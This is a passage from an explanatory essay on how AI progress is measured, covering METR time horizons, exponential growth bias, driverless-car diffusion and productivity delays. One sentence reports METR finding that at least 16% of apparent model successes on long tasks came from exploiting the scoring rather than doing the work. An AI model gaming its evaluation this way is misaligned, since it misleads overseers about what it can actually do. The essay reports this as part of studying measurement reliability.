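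You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu examined the second problem in a 2025 paper, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, and estimated that weak tests had inflated the reported scores by about six percentage points. That is far less than the rise from 4.4% to 72% in 2024. An error that stays the same from year to year also cancels out in comparisons between years. Leaked answers are a greater danger, because newer models train on newer data and so may have seen more of them.

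Code that passes a project's tests may still not be good enough to use. In August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of them, but when METR reviewed the passing code by hand, none of it was ready to use. Common problems were missing documentation and too few new tests. A benchmark that scores only whether code works therefore makes AI look closer to replacing a programmer than it is.

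Gary Marcus has a different objection, that METR counts a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time. Few employers would keep an assistant who failed at half their tasks. Under METR's formula, the time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. If b, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of it. GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would then fall to 34 minutes at 80% and less than a minute and a half at 99%.

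The objection is a sound warning about what a model can do unsupervised, but a weaker argument that progress is slow. As long as b stays the same, an improvement that doubles the 50% horizon also doubles the 80% and 99% horizons. The 99% figure is also a guess, because METR would need hundreds of very short tasks to measure such rare failures. Still, a 50% success rate is often enough for a programmer who can run the code and try again, while someone asking about a medicine, with no way to check the answer, needs a rate much closer to 99%.

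## Straight-line expectations of multiplying growth

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by repeated multiplication, such as a time horizon that keeps doubling. Someone with the bias expects the quantity to grow next year by about the same amount as last year, when it will grow by the same factor.

In a classic experiment published in 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed American students a made-up pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked for an intuitive guess at its value five years later. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 a year, so the answer was about 22,000. On problems like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the students to guess less than a tenth of the correct figure.

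Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, describe these errors with a simple model in which people multiply, but by too small a factor. If a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, their guesses grow by a factor of about e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. In the pollution example b is 1, so a β of 0.2 means multiplying by 1.22 a year instead of 2.72. Starting from 148, that gives about 400 five years later.

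In a 2009 paper, the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman looked for the bias in household finances. They used an American survey that asked people to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture and repaying the dealer in 12 monthly instalments, and to say how much they would repay in total and what interest rate that implied. Nearly all of them named too low a rate. Someone who expects to repay $1,200, for example, may call that 20% interest, but the true annual rate is about 35%, because the debt shrinks with each payment and the borrower owes much less than $1,000 for most of the year. The households with the largest errors borrowed more and saved less. The furniture question doesn't isolate the bias perfectly, since people can also get it wrong by forgetting that the debt shrinks.

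### Does teaching help?

Wagenaar and Sagaria found that explaining exponential growth to people beforehand didn't improve their guesses. Researchers got better results during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days. In one, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated growth over the period by 45.7%.

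In another experiment, some participants first read three sentences warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and their guesses followed the real curve more closely. In the last experiment, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead. Those who estimated in five three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered in one step. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, found a similarly strong bias among German students in November 2020, and one simple lesson reduced it.

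How growth is described matters too. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people how many cases a country with 974 cases would have after 30 days, giving some the daily growth rate and others the equivalent doubling time.

| Spread of the disease | Information given | Median answer | Correct answer | Share showing the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 9% a day | 5,000 | 12,923 | 65% |
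| Slow | Doubles every 8 days | 15,000 | 13,105 | 41% |
| Fast | 26% a day | 15,000 | 999,253 | 90% |
| Fast | Doubles every 3 days | 256,000 | 997,376 | 67% |

Doubling times helped a lot, but for the fast disease the typical answer was still only about a quarter of the correct one. Knowing about the bias isn't enough to avoid it either. In Schonger and Sele's *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), more than 80% of those who estimated case numbers expected other people to guess too low, and most of that group then guessed too low themselves.

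Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 participants to extrapolate scattered points, and found that people extend straight lines well but underestimate noisy exponential curves. The error was smaller on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 volunteers saw the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and estimated the cases on day 30. They were also much more accurate with a logarithmic chart.

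Expecting a straight line is a mistake only if the growth really is exponential. According to *COVID-19, mathematics education, and the evaluation of expert knowledge*, a straight line fitted the daily number of new illnesses in Germany before the first lockdown far better than an exponential curve. At the time, German experts and politicians were warning of exponential growth.

### Is this why people misjudge AI?

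None of these experiments were about AI. The closest evidence is the public's forecast of a late date for AI reaching eight-hour time horizons. Exponential growth bias could explain that forecast, but so could an expectation that AI will run into obstacles.

People who work with doubling times have also guessed too low. Researchers measured the length of tasks AI can do without writing out its reasoning. Their median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimated that the horizon of OpenAI's September 2026 model was probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra solved nearly all their tasks, so the true figure could be from eight minutes to an hour, but even eight minutes would be more than a year ahead of their prediction. Since they were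 forecasting with doubling times, straight-line thinking is unlikely to explain the miss.

### One person, disappointed and then surprised

Suppose AI's time horizon is one hour today and doubles every four months. An enthusiast expects it to grow by ten hours a year.

| Months from now | Actual horizon (hours) | Enthusiast's forecast (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 7.7 |
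| 12 | 8 | 11 |
| 15 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 18 | 22.6 | 16 |
| 24 | 64 | 21 |

For more than a year, the enthusiast thinks AI is behind schedule. The gap is largest after about nine months, when she expected a horizon of 8.5 hours and the best model manages 4.8. The horizon catches up with her forecast at about 15 months, and nine months later it is three times as long as she predicted, even though AI's doubling time has stayed constant and she hasn't revised her forecast.

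Her two errors were expecting too much at the start, perhaps because of hype, and not expecting the yearly gains to grow. Someone who makes only the second error is never disappointed. With these numbers, that is anyone who expects less than about two extra hours a year, because the real horizon is already growing that fast on the first day. Even someone who expects 100 extra hours a year waits only about 32 months for the real horizon to catch up.

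Knowing that growth is exponential doesn't guarantee a better forecast. A colleague who expects the horizon to double every seven months predicts 11 hours after two years, which is further from 64 than the enthusiast's 21.

### Amara's law

The enthusiast's experience matches *Amara's law*, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California, but it isn't clear when he first said it. The idea was already circulating by 1965, when the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited a "modern maxim" in his book *Libraries of the Future* that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten.

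Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, used GPS to illustrate the law in 2017. The American armed forces launched the first GPS satellite in 1978 to guide weapons, nearly cancelled the programme several times in the 1980s, and first used it in a war in 1991. GPS later spread to uses that few people expected in 1978, such as measuring runners' routes.

Most of the evidence for the law consists of examples like this, which people choose knowing that the technology succeeded. Supersonic passenger flight disappointed its enthusiasts in both the short run and the long run. The Economist estimates that six in ten technologies that fall into Gartner's trough never recover, which also counts against the law's second half. The first half fails for some AI benchmarks, since the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest greatly underestimated the next year's mathematics score. The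 law also doesn't define the short run or the long run, so if someone underestimates a technology five years ahead, a defender can say that five years was the long run.

The crossing curves are one of several possible reasons for the pattern. Second Thoughts suggests that the short-run half may come from problems whose full difficulty appears only as people solve them. Others read the law as a remark about how slowly people adopt a technology that already works.

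### How fast do time horizons double?

The four-month doubling time in the example is one of several that METR's data support. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a larger set of tasks. These are some of the results.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
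| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |

GPT-5's horizon had been 2 hours 17 minutes on the older tasks. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, and this lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the later figures here are probably a little high. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the correction cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, from about 14.5 hours to 12.

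The estimated doubling time depends on where the series starts. Using all models since 2019, METR gets 196 days, or about seven months. Starting in 2023 gives 131 days, a little over four months, and starting in 2024 gives 89 days. After the March correction, the estimate since 2023 was about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days.

Predictions depend heavily on the doubling time. A one-hour horizon grows to about 11 hours in two years if it doubles every seven months, 64 hours if it doubles every four months, and nearly 300 hours if it doubles every 89 days.

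Doubling times are shorter when measured from later starting dates. This looks like acceleration, and some of it probably is, but part of it comes from the choice of tasks. On the older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered METR's time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, and both changes make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. In 2023 and 2024, models also crossed the stretch below 30 minutes that Fithian found unusually easy, so their horizons could lengthen quickly without much improvement. That stretch can't explain growth since early 2025, because the best models were already past it by then.

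In the blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined another weakness in METR's method, which treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although it may come from only a few people, or from an estimate if nobody succeeded. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A plausible consistent error in human times would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but multiplying every model's horizon by the same amount doesn't change the time between doublings. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

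METR's time horizons are least reliable at the long end. In January, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed apparent successes on these long tasks, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate because the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. This is why METR has warned about measurements of horizons above 16 hours, a level that Claude Mythos Preview had reached by May.

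Newsroom America reports that, in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, progress on tasks a computer can check remains exponential. METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing new evaluations a year ago and now rates models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That is an improvement, but two grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

### Steady, accelerating or slowing?

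The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, scored GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's research, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI found that the index began rising about 90% faster in spring 2024, but it has risen in a nearly straight line since then.

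One well-known measure of AI rises by a steady amount each year while another keeps doubling, and both can describe the same progress. Naam's rule of thumb is that five index points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. Fifteen points a year is then three doublings, or one every four months. The table shows an imaginary model series over two years, including its chance of success on a task that takes a person four hours, calculated using METR's formula with b equal to 1.

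| Measure | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 150 | 165 | 180 |
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| Success on a four-hour task | 20% | 67% | 94% |

Progress on the index is steady, at 15 points each year. Progress measured in hours accelerates, with the yearly gain rising from seven hours to 56. Progress on the four-hour task slows, with the yearly gain falling from 47 percentage points to 27.

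The best scale depends on the purpose. A manager deciding how much work to hand over may care about hours, while someone with a particular four-hour job cares about the chance that AI will do it properly. But the exponential curve comes partly from METR's choice to measure in human time. METR's tasks range from seconds to days, and if each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by a similar amount, steady improvement will look like exponential growth when measured in hours. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, as one would expect if the scale produced part of the pattern.

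None of these measures shows how far AI still has to go to match people at everything. *AI is Racing Forward*, a late 2024 essay from Second Thoughts, compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, which can be very fast and still far from land.

"Accelerating" is a stronger claim when the index itself bends upwards, as METR found at Anthropic. TheZvi concedes that, on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, but he thinks its unreleased models rule that out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart without its trend lines and favours a mixture, with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before. METR's line rises by about 29 points a year, which would mean the time horizon doubles about every two months if Anthropic's points are equivalent to Epoch AI's.

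Naam thinks much of this was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which would explain why the industry's best score has kept rising by only 14 to 16 points a year. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models wasn't the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae. The two claims could both be true, since a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. But outsiders can't settle the question while most of METR's evidence remains secret.

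### "Exponentialism"

In the same 2017 essay, Brooks coined the word "exponentialism" for the belief that a quantity that has been doubling will keep doubling. His example was the iPod. A model costing about $400 had 10 gigabytes of storage in 2002 and 160 in 2007. Another ten years of annual doubling would have brought that to about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPhone that year had 256. Few customers wanted to carry more music than they could ever play, so growth slowed even though storage hadn't reached a physical limit. Brooks also called the success of deep learning an isolated event and said no law predicted when the next one would come. That part of his argument has held up less well, since large advances have followed quickly.

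Many growth processes follow an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off. METR doesn't fit one to time horizons because it has seen no sign of slowing, and without slowing, the ceiling is almost impossible to estimate from the data. Suppose the enthusiast's one-hour horizon were on an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours. After two years it would be 60 hours, compared with 64 under exponential growth, a difference far too small for METR to detect. After four years it would be about 800 hours instead of 4,096. Two years of apparently exponential growth are therefore poor evidence that the next two will be exponential.

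A better argument for slowing is that reinforcement learning can't keep taking a larger share of computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 blog post, estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributes the difference to this kind of training. Developers who spend 1% of their computing power on it can increase that amount fiftyfold by raising its share to half. After that, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power. The post therefore predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written essays on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". METR, however, saw no evidence at Anthropic of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

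Naam's objection would hold even if benchmark scores kept rising. He calculates that the horizons inferred from index scores are 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's agents reliably finish for its own researchers, and 41 times as long as the equivalent tasks at Google. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is only about 20 months of progress, but Naam argues that the gap is widening because AI is improving more slowly on real work than on benchmarks.

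OpenAI's figures partly support him. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fitting METR's formula to those four percentages gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling about every five months, close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents became much better at long tasks but still failed too many short ones to be dependable. The 80% figures are very rough because they extend the curve far below two hours, the shortest task length used in the fit. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If they handed over harder ones, the real gains were larger than these figures.

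## The delay between what AI can do and what it changes

Even when an AI system does a job dependably, years may pass before most people notice any difference. *Diffusion*, the spread of a technology through an economy after its invention, takes time because customers want more reliability than a demonstration needs, employers have to reorganise work, somebody has to pay for equipment and training, and there have to be rules on who may use the technology and who is liable when it fails. These delays are unusually easy to follow for driverless cars, which had a public first success, several promised dates, and regulators who now count the rides.

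### The desert race and the missed dates

In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to drive itself across a desert course. None of the 15 finalists finished, and the best covered just over seven miles. When DARPA held the race again on 8 October 2005, five vehicles completed the 132 miles, according to DARPA's *Grand Challenge*. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning Stanford team, said "The impossible has been achieved" (Orenstein, 2005, *Computerized Car Is Champ*). His team's modified Volkswagen, Stanley, averaged 19 miles an hour.

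Going from seven miles to 132 in under two years looked astonishingly fast to the teams. But the course tested only part of driving, since it had tunnels and more than a hundred sharp turns but no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Google hired Thrun and in 2009 started the driverless car project that later became Waymo.

By 2015 companies were promising dates for driverless cars. Baidu, the Chinese search company, expected to sell them to consumers by 2020, and in 2016 the president of the ride-hailing firm Lyft said most of its rides would be in fully autonomous cars within five years, according to Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* In 2017 newspapers were repeating an estimate of 10 million self-driving cars on American roads by 2020, according to Hagerty's *Self-driving cars seem further away than ever*. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2015 that his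 cars would drive themselves in 2017. In 2019 he promised over a million driverless taxis "next year for sure", as quoted in The Drive's *Elon Musk promised 1 million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020*.

Driverless cars arrived later than expected. Phoenix allowed Waymo to run autonomous taxis in 2018, but *Driverless Cars Stall*, a 2019 review, noted that only a few people in a limited area could use them. In July 2020, GearBrain (2020) reported no sign that a completely self-driving car was coming soon. Three months later, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area.

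The stall disappointed people who had believed the promises. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had been skeptical, and in January 2018 he published predictions with much later dates. Brooks (2021) wrote that predictions readers had found pessimistic three years earlier now looked obvious.

### Half a million rides a week

Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 less than two years later, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. That is a doubling about every seven months or faster. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said the company was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and its co-chief executive repeated the goal in February.

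With the year nearly over, Waymo is about halfway there. InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* reports over 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 American cities, about as many rides as in spring. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the most exact figures, which come from California's regulator. Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, which suggests that roughly 70% of its rides are in California. September was a record month, but only 8% above April's peak, and total rides from July to September were 3% lower than in the previous three months.

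In 2018, Waymo spoke of 20,000 cars making up to a million trips a day in the near future, according to GearBrain. Waymo now makes a little over 70,000 trips a day with about 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*.

How fast this looks depends a lot on where people live. Driverless taxis became ordinary in San Francisco within about two years, but someone in Madrid, where Waymo hopes to start in 2027, has seen nothing change since 2005. The numbers are still tiny on a national scale. Liberal.gr notes that Uber's customers take more than a million rides an hour worldwide, so Waymo's weekly total equals about half an hour of Uber's.

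### Reliability, law and liability

Musk's critics had warned about rare conditions. In a Business Insider article on his missed deadlines, the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer gave black ice and dirt roads as examples of what a fully self-driving car would have to handle. Drivers encounter few such conditions on an ordinary day, so a car can seem nearly finished and still need years of work.

Waymo's cars are now very safe on average. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that, by the company's own figures, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

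On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes three Waymos entering a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another trying to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo had already withdrawn from freeways in May because of construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to correct the fault, and returned in late July. After the ban it suspended freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas.

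The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars, while its crashes per million miles are falling. The freeway ban is compatible with the falling crash rate because driverless cars, like chatbots, have uneven abilities. The public also sees individual failures more readily than average performance.

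Reliability also determines which products are practical. Waymo's remote staff helped its Californian cars 161,824 times between July and September, according to Hubbard, or about once every 200 miles. A typical American driver covers that distance in less than a week. A taxi company can employ people to provide that help, but a family whose car stopped for remote help every week would probably want to be able to drive it themselves. This may partly explain why driverless taxis have arrived before the driverless family cars that Baidu and Tesla promised.

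Legal barriers can delay the use of self-driving cars that already work. Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis.

Liability also makes companies cautious. A person who crashes a car usually takes the blame, but a robotaxi company is responsible for every car it runs, and one accident can shut it down. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and the robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it thought the company had misrepresented what happened, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

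Checking AI's work in offices and hospitals also uses up some of the time it saves. A doctor who remains liable for a diagnosis, for example, has to check the machine's answer. This may be another reason Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists turned out to be wrong.

### Computers, dynamos and the J-curve

Economists noticed this delay long before driverless cars. In a 1987 book review for the New York Times, Robert Solow, who won that year's Nobel Prize in economics, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour of work had grown by almost 3% a year from the late 1940s to 1973, but only about half as fast from 1973 to 1987, even though companies were buying more and more computers. Growth returned to about 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, and many economists attribute much of the increase to computers.

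In a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with the electric motor. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't reach half until about 1920.

David attributed the delay to the layout of factories. A steam engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Owners therefore packed machines close to the shaft, on several floors, and had to turn the whole shaft even if only one machine was working. The first factories to adopt electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept everything else, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in a cheap single-storey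 building, and stop one without stopping the rest.

But an owner with a working steam factory had little reason to knock it down, so the change did not come until old plants wore out and electricity became cheaper. When it came in the 1920s, annual productivity growth in manufacturing rose by about five percentage points, and David found that the growth in electric motors could account statistically for about half of the increase.

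People now often use David's paper to argue that large gains from AI are on their way. The paper shows that a large effect can follow a long delay. But other technologies had no large effect even after a long delay, and David chose one that had succeeded. Examples chosen to illustrate Amara's law have the same weakness.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson gave a more general account in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A company that adopts a major new technology also has to spend money on things its accounts hardly record as assets, such as retraining staff and redesigning work. This table shows what happens at an imaginary firm of 100 people.

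| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff doing ordinary work | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Staff redesigning the work | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output | $10 million | $9 million | $11.2 million |
| Measured output per person | $100,000 | $90,000 | $112,000 |
| Output per person if the redesign counts as output | $100,000 | $100,000 | $112,000 |

The firm had a flat year, in which a tenth of its staff were making something useful that nobody counted, and then a 12% improvement. But statisticians would record a 10% fall followed by a 24% jump. On a graph, the measured line dips before it climbs, like a letter J.

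Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would have made the level of American productivity 15.9% higher than the official figure by the end of 2017. They had to infer most of that investment from share prices, reasoning that investors value a firm's know-how as well as its machines. If investors were paying for something else, such as a firm's power to charge high prices, the estimate is too high.

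The J-curve can also become an excuse, because supporters of any technology can present disappointing results as the dip before the climb. Waymo, for example, spends heavily on mapping streets, on depots and on remote staff. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo and some unrelated businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million between July and September. The loss was 43% larger than a year earlier. Losses like this would occur whether Waymo was building something valuable or running a service that can never make a profit. Hubbard's data give some reason for doubt, because 47.9% of the miles Waymo's Californian cars drove that quarter were without a passenger, up from 41.1% the quarter before.

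### Who uses AI now, and what it has changed

Measures of AI adoption are rising, but measures closer to profits are rising more slowly or not at all. The Census Bureau figures below appear in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026. The McKinsey figures come from *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey the consultancy published the same month.

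| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| US adults who use chatbots (Gottfried and colleagues) | 33% (2024) | 49% (February 2026) |
| US firms using AI (Census Bureau) | 18% | 22%, eight months later |
| Firms with revenue above $1 billion that are expanding their use of AI agents (McKinsey) | 27% | 40%, a year later |
| Firms reporting any effect of AI on earnings (McKinsey) | About the same | 37% |

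Chatbot use may have risen more than it appears. In 2024 Pew asked people whether they had ever used a chatbot, which would count anyone who had tried one once, but in 2026 it asked whether they use them. About a quarter of adults now use chatbots every day, and 38% of employed adults use them for work.

Firms are adopting AI more slowly. If the Census figure keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms will be using AI by about 2031, which would still be faster than the electric motor spread. But a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a car manufacturer, and big companies adopt first. Brookings cites a study of 2018 data in which fewer than 6% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 18% of workers. Firm size also partly explains why surveys disagree so much. At one point the Census Bureau found about 9% of firms using AI and McKinsey found 72%.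 The Bureau surveyed a representative sample, with few large firms, while McKinsey's respondents came disproportionately from large corporations.

McKinsey's flat 37% is the most discouraging number in the table, but "any effect" is a crude measure. A firm that saved 0.1% last year and 5% this year would answer yes both times, so the effect could grow a lot without changing the percentage. The answers are also managers' estimates, and METR's trial with experienced programmers showed how badly people can misjudge whether AI is helping them.

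The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang counted what programmers did instead of relying on opinions. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases, the finished versions that programmers publish, rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

Those two percentages are consistent if writing code is only part of making software. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180%). The release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of the old time, so a team can produce about 30% more releases. The other 64%, which includes deciding what to build, reviewing code and fixing faults, takes as long as before. On these assumptions, even AI that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only 56%. So a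 company can report that AI writes most of its code without coming close to doubling the amount of software it produces.

That calculation assumes the extra code is as good as the old code, which we can't confirm from the study's figures. It's also possible that downloads didn't increase simply because people have only so much use for new software.

### Slow adopters or weaker abilities?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, however quickly laboratories improve their models. They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing AI methods, building products, and getting people to adopt them. Adoption can go no faster than people and institutions change their habits, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

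The best evidence against them is the growth in users and revenue. Google's Gemini app has reached a billion users, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called its growth the fastest of any product in Google's history. Quarterly revenue at Google's cloud business, which sells computing power and AI services, more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in 2025 was almost twice what the AI Digest's forecasters had expected. Customers who gained nothing would presumably stop paying eventually.

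Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a chatbot is free and runs on phones people already own, so its first hundred million users are weaker evidence than the first hundred million buyers of an expensive computer. About 40% of working-age Americans were using generative AI in late 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Revenue is better evidence than a count of users because it reflects how much customers are willing to pay for. But it only measures spending, and some of Google's cloud customers are themselves AI companies, such as Anthropic.

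Both sides can accept nearly all of these numbers, but they disagree about why AI's effects are still small compared with its test scores. If the cause is slow adoption, the abilities are real and most of the gains will arrive even if models stop improving. Second Thoughts took this view of applications in late 2024, guessing that people would need a decade to find all the uses of the models that existed then. But the same essay also argued that tests favour tidy tasks, which make AI look more capable than it is. If weaker abilities are the main cause, firms are sensible to hold back, and reorganising will not produce the missing gains.

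Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the software company Epic, whose own tests had been encouraging. Outside researchers who checked it at one hospital system in 2021 found that it had missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. The system's ability was clearly weak, and hospitals had adopted it too fast.

The delay in driverless cars up to 2020 was mostly a matter of ability. Waymo had permission to operate in Phoenix and money from Google, but it still carried few people in a small area. Since then the causes have been more mixed. In office work, the cause of the delay is harder to judge. OpenAI's researchers have every reason to use its agents and no regulator in the way, yet the agents still fail at most tasks that take a person four to eight hours, which suggests that ability is the limit. METR's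 estimate of a large speed-up at Anthropic suggests instead that AI has large effects where people adopt it fully. But both companies do mainly programming and research, where AI is strongest, so their results don't show what would happen at an insurance company that adopted AI just as eagerly.

Better data could separate the two explanations. Researchers could follow firms that keep the same model for several years. If the firms' gains keep growing, the delay came from learning and reorganising, and if gains appear only when a new model arrives, it came from the limits of the old model. The Census Bureau could link firms' answers about AI to its records of their sales and payrolls, and compare new firms, which have no old routines to undo, with established ones. AI companies could publish how often their systems finish real tasks and how long people spend checking the results. If checking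 time per task falls with each new model, the models' limited ability was part of the cause.

California's robotaxi rules already offer a small test of this sort. In mid-August the state approved Waymo's expansion into San Diego and Sacramento, and by mid-November the company was carrying passengers in San Diego, so the need for approval had caused at least part of the delay there. On freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can recognise construction zones, and after one recall and two withdrawals it hasn't yet done so.
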